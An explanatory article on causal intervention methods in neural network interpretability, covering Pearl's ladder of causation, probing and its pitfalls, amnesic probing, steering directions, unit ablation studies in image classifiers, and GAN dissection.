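# Causal intervention methods in neural network interpretability: history, evidence and disputes

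## What it means to intervene on a neural network

Causal intervention methods are experiments in which researchers change something inside a neural network, run it, and measure how its output differs. They belong to interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. The field exists because nobody chooses a network's individual weights or records what each one is for. Programmers write a training procedure, which adjusts these millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good enough.

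Anyone with a copy of a trained network can inspect every number in it and still be unable to say why it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The philosophers Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one could write out a large language model in full as a single mathematical function, and the formula would still not explain its behaviour in a particular case. An explanation has to identify which parts do what, and the most direct way to find out is to change a part and watch what happens.

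### The parts of a network

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and processes it in layers. The first layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on until the output. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each is the value of one unit, or neuron. In convolutional networks, which process images by sliding the same small detectors across the whole picture, "unit" can also mean a feature map, the full grid of values that one detector produces. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations change with every input.

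All these intermediate values pass through the computer's memory, so a few lines of code can read any of them or overwrite one before the next layer uses it. In an intervention, the experimenter sets part of the network's internal state, or of its weights, to a chosen value and lets the rest compute as usual. The change affects only the computations that come after it.

Much of the research in later sections concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each position in the text then has its own running state, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave an influential description of it, in which each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and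 adds the result back in. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a set of weightings over the current token and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current position. In the Colosseum sentence, a head working at "in" might put most of its weight on the tokens of "Colosseum" and so bring information about the building to the place where the next word has to come out. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. They multiply the stream by a matrix of weights, usually into a much longer list of units, apply a nonlinear function, and multiply back down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),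 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a whole transformer layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer, and Attn(h) is the sum of what all the layer's heads contribute. Because the contributions add, an experimenter can remove one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer. Later layers then receive a different stream, though, and may compute something different.

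After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Experimenters often measure the logit difference, which is the score for one answer minus the score for a rival. If "Rome" scores 2 points above "Paris", the model gives "Rome" about 7.4 times the probability of "Paris" (e² ≈ 7.4).

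### Seeing a value and setting it

Suppose a researcher notices that a unit in a chatbot has a high activation whenever the chatbot refuses a request. There are at least two possible explanations. The unit may help produce the refusal, or an earlier layer may detect a harmful request and cause both the high activation and the refusal by separate routes. The researcher can help distinguish these by forcing the activation high on a harmless request, or low on a harmful one, and checking whether the chatbot refuses. Recording more conversations would not be enough, because the high activation and the refusal would occur together under either explanation.

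The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this distinction its standard notation. P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x happened to occur. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone intervenes to make x occur. The two can differ greatly. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records show how much customers bought when the price was high in the past, but whatever raised the price then, perhaps a shortage or a holiday rush, also affected how much they bought. The do-operation disconnects a variable from whatever normally determines it. In a neural network, the code does this literally, by replacing the value that the earlier layers computed with another one.

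Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder:

- Association is a matter of seeing. Does this unit's value go with refusals?
- Intervention is a matter of doing. If someone forces the unit to zero, how often does the model refuse?
- Counterfactuals concern a single case, looked at again. The model refused this particular request; would it have refused had the unit been zero?

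No amount of evidence from a lower rung can settle a question on a higher one. Even a perfect controlled experiment on a drug cannot establish the counterfactual of what would have happened to a particular treated patient without it, because nobody can go back and observe the same patient untreated.

An experimenter can easily rerun a network on the same request with one unit set to zero and observe the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) nonetheless argue in *Position* that most counterfactual claims about language models remain unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two points conflict less than they seem to, because rerunning a prompt shows only what would have happened had certain numbers been different. Researchers usually want to know what would have happened had the model represented the request as harmless, and to find out, they must already know which numbers represent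 that idea and nothing else.

### Necessity, sufficiency and a network with three units

Experimenters mostly want to establish whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when they remove it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Barez and colleagues define the terms this way, and test necessity by deletion and sufficiency by a transplant. In a transplant, experimenters run the network on an input that does not produce the behaviour, insert the component's value from an input that does, and see whether the behaviour appears. This test is slightly weaker than the definition requires because the rest of the network is still running, so success shows only that the component is sufficient given the rest of the network's activity.

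These tests can disagree with each other and with correlation, as a very small network shows. Its input is 1 if a feature (such as a cat in a photograph) is present and 0 if it is absent. Three units, U, A and B, each copy the input. The weight leading out of U is 0, so U affects nothing. The weights leading out of A and B are both 1, and the output is A + B, capped at 1, so either A or B alone is enough to bring it to its maximum.

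| Feature | Values forced by the experimenter | U | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| present | U = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| present | A = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| present | B = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| present | A = 0 and B = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| absent | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| absent | U = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| absent | A = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| absent | B = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

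Someone who only records activations finds that all three units correlate perfectly with the output. U looks as important as A and B, and more recordings won't distinguish them. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use a similar constructed network to argue against probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. The probe finds information that, by design, plays no part in producing the output. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use of it.

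Deleting one unit at a time leads to the opposite mistake. No single deletion changes the output, so A and B look as idle as U. Only deleting A and B together brings the output down to 0, which shows that the pair is necessary even though neither unit is necessary on its own.

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, and likewise without Billy's. If something is a cause only when the effect would not have happened without it, then neither throw caused the bottle to break, which is a strange conclusion. Millière and Buckner use a less strict definition from the philosopher James Woodward: X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention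 on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. A is a direct cause under this definition because changing it from 0 to 1 while B is held at 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. U is not, because changing it has no effect on the output, whatever values A and B are held at.

The bottom rows of the table show the way around the problem that takes the least computation. Forcing A to 1 when the feature is absent switches the output on, while forcing U to 1 does nothing. Mueller recommends running experiments in both directions for this reason. The other remedy is to delete units in combination, but the computation required grows very fast. A layer of 1,000 units contains 499,500 pairs, and the number of possible subsets has 302 digits.

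Insertion can also miss units that the output depends on. If the toy network instead outputs A + B − 1, with a floor of 0, it needs both units. Deleting either one then removes the output, but inserting only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the two cases as an OR gate and an AND gate. They suggest the more careful terms "necessary to maintain" a behaviour and "sufficient to restore" it for what the experiments establish, and stress that neither implies the other.

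It is less clear how often real networks behave like the first toy network. Mueller notes that redundancy is common in trained networks but that, as of 2024, nobody had shown strict simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The contributions of components with similar effects usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. The result also depends on where the experimenter measures. In the toy network, deleting either unit lowers A + B from 2 to 1 before the cap, so measuring the sum there would reveal both units.

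### Why networks suit this kind of experiment

An experimenter can run the same input through the same weights twice, changing one number inside the network on the second run, so any difference in the output scores comes from that change. A medical trial cannot do this, because a person cannot both receive a drug and go without it at the same moment. It compares a treated group with an untreated one instead, and chance differences between the groups blur the result.

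Hidden causes are also much less of a problem. Geiger and colleagues describe neural networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", without the usual obstacle of unobserved variables. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, arguing that the graph of a network's computations is already a complete causal graph from input to output. Researchers still have to find a far smaller graph that a person can understand and that accurately accounts for the network's behaviour.

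Neuroscientists have far less access to the brain than researchers have to an artificial network. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists the differences. A neuroscientist makes noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons and eventually loses access to them when probes are removed or animals die. Switching neurons on and off took a major technical advance, optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified cells. In an artificial network, researchers can record and overwrite any unit over millions of inputs, and others elsewhere can study the same unit. Artificial networks can also have far fewer distinct neurons to study. The essay puts the first visual area of the human brain at about 150 million neurons and the early layers of InceptionV1, a well-known image network, at about 1,000 distinct ones, because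 a convolutional network reuses each detector across the image.

An experimenter who overwrites a value inside a network must choose what to replace it with. Zero is the obvious choice, but it may have no special meaning for the layers that follow. An average over many inputs can also mislead. Mueller cites the case of two units whose joint values always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a state the network never enters by itself. If the output collapses after this replacement, the cause may be the lost information or just the unusual values. Mueller and colleagues treat zeros, averages, added noise and values from other inputs as different operations that will pick out different components, so a claim that a component matters is incomplete without a description of the replacement.

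Four kinds of intervention recur in the research. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from an unrelated input, to test whether a behaviour persists without it. Activation patching copies an activation from the network's run on one input into its run on another, to test whether the output changes to reflect the first input. Rewriting weights changes the network itself, so it affects how the network processes every later input. Swapping learned parts uses an optimisation procedure to search for a combination of units that will have the effect the researcher predicted when exchanged between runs, then makes that exchange.

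## Correlational evidence and why it came to be judged insufficient

During the 2010s, most researchers who looked inside neural networks recorded activations without changing them. Networks had grown too large to read weight by weight, but methods that needed only recordings were fast enough to use on them. Researchers measured how much more strongly single units responded to one class of image than to others (their class selectivity), drew maps of attention weights and, above all, trained probes. Mueller and colleagues link the rise of probing to transformer language models such as BERT and GPT-2, which far outperformed their predecessors for reasons nobody could explain.

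### What a probe's accuracy measures

A researcher probing a language model for parts of speech starts with many sentences in which human annotators have labeled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The researcher runs the sentences through the model, saves one layer's activations for every word, and trains the probe to predict the labels from those activations while the model's weights stay fixed. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix A, adds a constant b and picks the label with the highest score in Ah + b. An MLP probe has a layer of nonlinear units between its input and output, so it can learn more complicated patterns. The probe's accuracy is its share of correct labels on new sentences, which means little without a comparison to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

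A probe may predict part of speech accurately because the language model's representations encode it, or because the probe has learned to infer it from something simpler, such as the word's identity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for the second possibility. The test randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so that "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appears. The language model could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

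They applied this to ELMo, a recurrent language model. On real parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and an MLP probe 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the MLP probe 92.8%. Because the MLP probe does nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, its success is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe also reached 96.3% on real tags when the recurrent layers above ELMo's word embeddings had random, untrained weights.

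Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need baselines but objected that the random tags in control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas a control task always gives it the same tag, which rewards pure memorisation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed instead measuring how much information it takes to transmit both the probe and the labels. A complex probe then scores worse than a simple one that reaches the same accuracy.

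### Information a network has no use for

A better probe does not help if a network contains the information but does not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the trained networks for tense, using ordinary sentences in the past and present tenses.

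A probe reached 82.8% accuracy on one network trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on the same architecture trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information the probe used came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. With randomly initialized embeddings, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task on strings of letters in which only the first letter mattered. They inserted a "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it had no bearing on the answer. Networks with fewer units retained less information about it, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain much of their input even when the task does not require it.

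Researchers had a similar argument about attention weights, which seem to show which words a model relied on. Both sides tested their claims by changing the weights rather than only observing them. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that altering the weights for one example at a time does not produce a model that anyone could have trained. When they trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones. They added that an explanation can be reasonable without being the only one.

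### Using a probe to change the model

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) was among the first studies to combine decoding with intervention. Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes to read from the state of an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward, whether the verb should be singular or plural. Subject-verb agreement in English is hard for a model when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets is". A probe on the upper layer's memory was correct 91% of the time in sentences where the LSTM went on to prefer the right verb, but only 65% of the time when it preferred the wrong one. In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, the information about number was already poor just after the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

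The researchers paused the LSTM after the subject and compared the probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number. They used the gradient of the probe's error to adjust the activations slightly in the direction that reduced the error, then let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM had slightly preferred "suggest". The adjustment lowered the score of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and barely changed the score of "suggests".

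The experimenters supplied the right answer for every sentence, so the LSTM could not have made this improvement by itself. They described no control with random changes of the same size, though there is no reason to expect random changes to favour the correct verb. The result is good evidence that shifting the LSTM's activations along the probe's direction affects the verb. Deleting that direction would test whether the LSTM depends on it without intervention.

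### Erasing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, carried out the deletion on BERT, which predicts words from their context. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property. Call its weights W.
2. Replace every activation vector h with Ph, where P is a projection chosen so that WPh = 0. This probe now has nothing left to read.
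3. Train a new probe on what remains, and project again. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the commonest label, give or take one percentage point.

They then had BERT predict words from the erased activations. Because removing any directions may worsen predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's final layer has 768 dimensions. With nothing removed, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time in the version of the test where the word was visible.

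| Property | Accuracy of guessing | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
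| Start of phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly relies on something close to parts of speech, since erasing them does far more damage than random removal. Probes can also read where phrases begin and end, yet erasing that information from the final layer does no harm. BERT may use it only in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words and erased phrase boundaries from those layers, erasure from the middle layers did the most damage. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because erasing them took 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random is almost as destructive. With the words masked, both kinds of removal left BERT at 4.7% accuracy, which is no evidence of use by the paper's own rule.

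Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance. The rank correlation was within 0.1 of zero (p = 0.87), but with only six properties it needed to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test had little chance of detecting a relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model uses a property, because probes read them easily even though the model could do without them.

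Probes can also point to the wrong layer. When words were masked, erasing information about coarse parts of speech hurt predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could accurately recover that information only towards the last layers.

The method erases only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered the property from what was left. It also removes anything that correlates with the property. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes a more precise version, which changes the property's encoded value instead of erasing it. Vig and colleagues had meanwhile applied causal mediation analysis to individual neurons and attention heads.

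### The case for correlational work

Probing takes little work because researchers can train any number of probes on the same saved activations, while interventional evidence, as Joshi and colleagues note, takes many experiments and people to judge the outputs. Probes also help researchers decide what to test. Giulianelli and colleagues used them to find where information became corrupted in their LSTM, and so knew where to pause it. Amnesic probing relies on probes to find the directions to erase.

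Sometimes it is enough to know that information is present in a network's representations. Ravichander and colleagues point out that someone who plans to build another system on those representations wants to know what information they contain, whether or not the original network used it.

A failed probe may be more informative than a successful one, since a model can hardly use information it does not have. But failure shows only that this kind of probe did not find the information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream, even though the task information cannot be decoded from the stream using the model's own output matrix. The paper also tests an MLP probe on ten such cases and finds the information in five.

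### Reading a direction and steering with it

Recent models can still have information without using it. When asked a question that circulated in early 2026, whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most leading models answered "walk", overlooking that the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, collected 100 scenarios with a similar unstated requirement, and also wrote versions that removed the requirement and versions that stated it. Two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, each answered about 76% correctly when the requirement was unstated and 94% when the prompt stated it.

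Probes predicted from the models' activations whether the requirement applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen and 88.0% in GPT-OSS. Li and colleagues then copied the activations at the last token of the explicit prompt into the run on the hidden version, at the layer where the probe worked best. In Qwen this raised the log-probability gap between the right answer and the tempting one by 6.38, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 590. In GPT-OSS the gap barely changed (−0.07).

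Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS encodes the requirement but doesn't use it in the decision. That is plausible, but the evidence covers only two models and one layer in each. The probe may have partly detected traces of how the prompts were edited. The transplant also replaced the whole state at the last token, so Qwen's improvement may not have come from the direction the probe used.

Steering experiments test a direction on its own by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream and checking whether the output shifts towards the concept. The best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering. Suppose unit 1 holds the concept plus some noise, and unit 2 holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the noise and leaves the concept. Steering along that direction raises unit 1 but also lowers unit 2, which has nothing to do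 with the concept. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept lies along unit 1 alone.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much that variation is ignored. A small λ gives a direction like the subtracting probe, and a very large λ gives the direction of Δμ. The directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In all three models tested, the best probe for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of Δμ. The best probe for sentiment steered about as well as Δμ, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

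Some of the information a probe detects has little effect on later layers. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) estimated that a model's output is sensitive to changes along only a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. When they restricted probes to the more influential directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

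A probe's confidence did not predict the effect of steering on the same question either, at least for the medical questions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), where the correlation was −0.002. But steering can fail even when the direction is relevant. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of adding a probe's direction at one layer faded within a few layers, but adding it at a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output. Something similar may explain why a transplant at a single layer had no effect on GPT-OSS, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that changing several layers at once might have worked.

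## Deleting units in image networks: are selective neurons important?

Researchers were deleting parts of artificial networks well before those networks were useful. The method comes from neuropsychology, which infers what a part of the brain does from the abilities patients lose when a stroke or an injury damages it. If a patient can no longer do X but can still do Y, X may just be harder, so that any damage affects it first. A second patient who has lost Y but kept X rules that out. Neuropsychologists call the pair a double dissociation, and many took it as evidence that the brain has separate modules for X and Y.

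Artificial networks are useful for checking this inference because their builders know whether they have modules. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice trained a small network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, and then damaged it in various places. Damage in any one place made the network confuse some words that look alike and others that have related meanings. People with one form of acquired dyslexia make the same mixture of errors, which might otherwise suggest two separate injuries. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a network of this kind in different places and produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although no part of the network was reserved for either. Two deletions with opposite effects are therefore weak evidence for two modules.

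In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the method on a simulated 1970s microprocessor running video games, a system that engineers understand completely. They removed its transistors one by one and found that removing some of them stopped one game but not the others. Each transistor performs an elementary operation that one game happened to need and the others did not, so it would be wrong to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Likewise, if deleting a part harms only one behaviour, that behaviour depends on the part, but the part may still do something much more general.

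### Selectivity and damage

By the 2010s researchers had found many units in image networks that respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as dog heads or bicycle wheels, and it was natural to explain a network by listing what its units respond to. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether networks depend on such units more than on others. They measured each unit's class selectivity with a formula adapted from neuroscience:

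selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on pictures of cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active only for cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

The experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues deleted a unit by holding its activation at zero. In their CIFAR-10 networks, this did less damage than holding the activation at its average.

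They first tested how much networks depend on single units of any kind. They shuffled some of the training labels, so that a picture of a truck might be labelled "frog". A network can get such a label right only by memorising it. They then deleted more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. Accuracy fell faster in networks that had memorised shuffled labels than in networks trained on true ones, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster fall. The proposed explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network needs.

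The pattern also appeared without shuffling. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on unaltered CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights). The five networks that did best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that did worst. The learning rate may have affected both accuracy and robustness to deletion, so this does not prove that depending on single units makes a network generalise badly. Such dependence is still a useful sign of poor generalisation. Across another 192 CIFAR-10 networks with various training settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

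Networks can also withstand deletions because several units carry the same information. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of units at each step. When Morcos and colleagues used it to train networks on shuffled labels, the networks tolerated deletions up to roughly that fraction and then failed quickly. A network could do this by copying what one unit carries to just enough others, like units A and B in the three-unit network.

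Morcos and colleagues then deleted units one at a time and compared the rise in the network's error on test images with each unit's selectivity. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, the correlation would be strongly positive. In the digit network the rank correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be deleted with hardly any effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Deleting selective units from the ImageNet network did no more damage than deleting others.

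In the CIFAR-10 network, selectivity rises with depth, and deletions in early layers do more damage. Pooling the layers would therefore produce some negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation layer by layer, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

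They concluded that selective units may be unnecessary and perhaps even harmful, and that explaining networks through such units may mislead. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, supported this conclusion because it lowered selectivity and made networks more robust to deletion. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes. A unit that detects wheels gets a modest score if cars, trucks and bicycles are separate classes, and the experiments do not show how much such units matter.

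### One class among 365

Morcos and colleagues had measured damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also measured it for each class separately. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They deleted a unit by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero.

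One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Deleting it lowers the network's overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowers accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

The numbers are compatible because the test set contains 200 images of each scene, or 73,000 in all. A drop of 23 points on 200 youth hostel images means 46 more mistakes, and a drop of 15 points on 200 bedroom images means 30 more. Those 76 mistakes lower overall accuracy by 76/73,000, or about 0.1 points. Some other classes also lose accuracy and a few gain a little, so the total drop is roughly 0.2 points. Even a unit whose removal took one class from 100% to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 1/365, or 0.27 points, through that class.

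Dilution among hundreds of classes cannot be the whole explanation, though, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten. With ten classes, a 23-point loss in one would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to detect. Both findings can still be true. Suppose that deleting one unit lowers accuracy by 20 points in a single class, while deleting another lowers it by 2 points in each of the ten. The first unit is probably selective and the second probably is not, but both deletions lower overall accuracy by 2 points, so a correlation between selectivity and overall damage would not reflect the difference.

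That fits what Zhou and colleagues found in the Places network. Deleting more selective units lowered overall accuracy less, in agreement with Morcos and colleagues, but lowered accuracy more on the class that was most affected. The bed unit was not exceptional. Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no single deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

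Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will do badly by chance after almost any change. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units, then set one coordinate to zero and rotated back. The two rotations cancel out, so any damage comes from the deleted coordinate. Choosing the worst class exaggerates the damage here too, yet the worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they deleted a unit. The network therefore concentrates information about particular classes in its units more than in arbitrary directions through the same activations.

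Information about a class is usually spread over more than one unit. In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues picked a class and deleted units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Averaged over all the classes, deleting five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting the same number of random units made almost no difference.

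A unit's selectivity is also only a rough guide to what the network uses it for. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class's accuracy would fall most when the unit was deleted. On networks it had not seen in training, it was right 38% of the time, far better than guessing among 365 classes. Inferring what a unit detects from the effect of deleting it is risky too. Deleting the bed unit lowered accuracy on youth hostels more than on any other class, so someone who knew only that result might have called it a youth hostel unit, repeating the Donkey Kong mistake. The images that activate it most strongly show that it detects beds.

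### Training networks with less selectivity

How much a network relies on single units depends partly on its training. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, deleting a single unit there did much less harm to the worst-hit class, and accuracy fell by about 2 points. Deletion alone cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) object to the earlier studies, including Morcos's own, because the rest of a trained network has learned to work with the deleted unit in place. The damage therefore shows only the effect of removing a unit from a network that has adapted to it. They add that redundancy can hide the importance of selective units, and cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity looked unimportant when units were deleted one at a time but beneficial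 when deletions accumulated.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened on training instead. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, and they added a term to it:

loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity)

When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training pushes it down; a positive α has the opposite effect. The output layer was exempt because a classifier's output units have to be selective.

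| Network and dataset | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | about 1 point lower |

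Raising selectivity significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether training had only spread the same selectivity over combinations of units, which the formula does not measure. They searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. Except in the last two convolutional layers, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had suppressed selectivity rather than just moving it. In those two layers, which are close to the output, the maximum hardly changed, so the networks still had class-selective directions there that did not line up with single units.

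This is good evidence that image classifiers can work with far less class selectivity than they normally develop. It is weaker evidence about whether selective units matter in a normally trained network, and the bed unit shows that some do. Leavitt and Morcos changed every layer before the output at once, throughout training, so they tested what a network could have learned. Zhou and colleagues deleted one unit from a trained network to test what that network depended on. Both experiments can be described as testing whether selective units are "necessary", which made the disagreement seem larger than it was.

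### Forcing units on as well as off

Deleting units from a network that generates images lets experimenters see which objects disappear, whereas in a classifier they see only changes in the scores for each class. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture of, say, a church or a living room. The later layers of a GAN draw the whole picture from the activations of the layer being studied, so if the picture contains a tree, that layer must contain information about it. Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether particular units carry this information and cause the tree to appear.

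"GAN Dissection" first looked for correlations between units and objects. It enlarged each unit's feature map to the size of the image, marked the area where the activation was above a threshold, and compared it with the area that a separate vision model labelled as an object such as a table or sofa. The score was the overlap between the two areas divided by the total area they covered. In a GAN trained on dining rooms, one unit scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and angle. It was one of 31 units in its 512-unit layer that matched tables or parts of tables.

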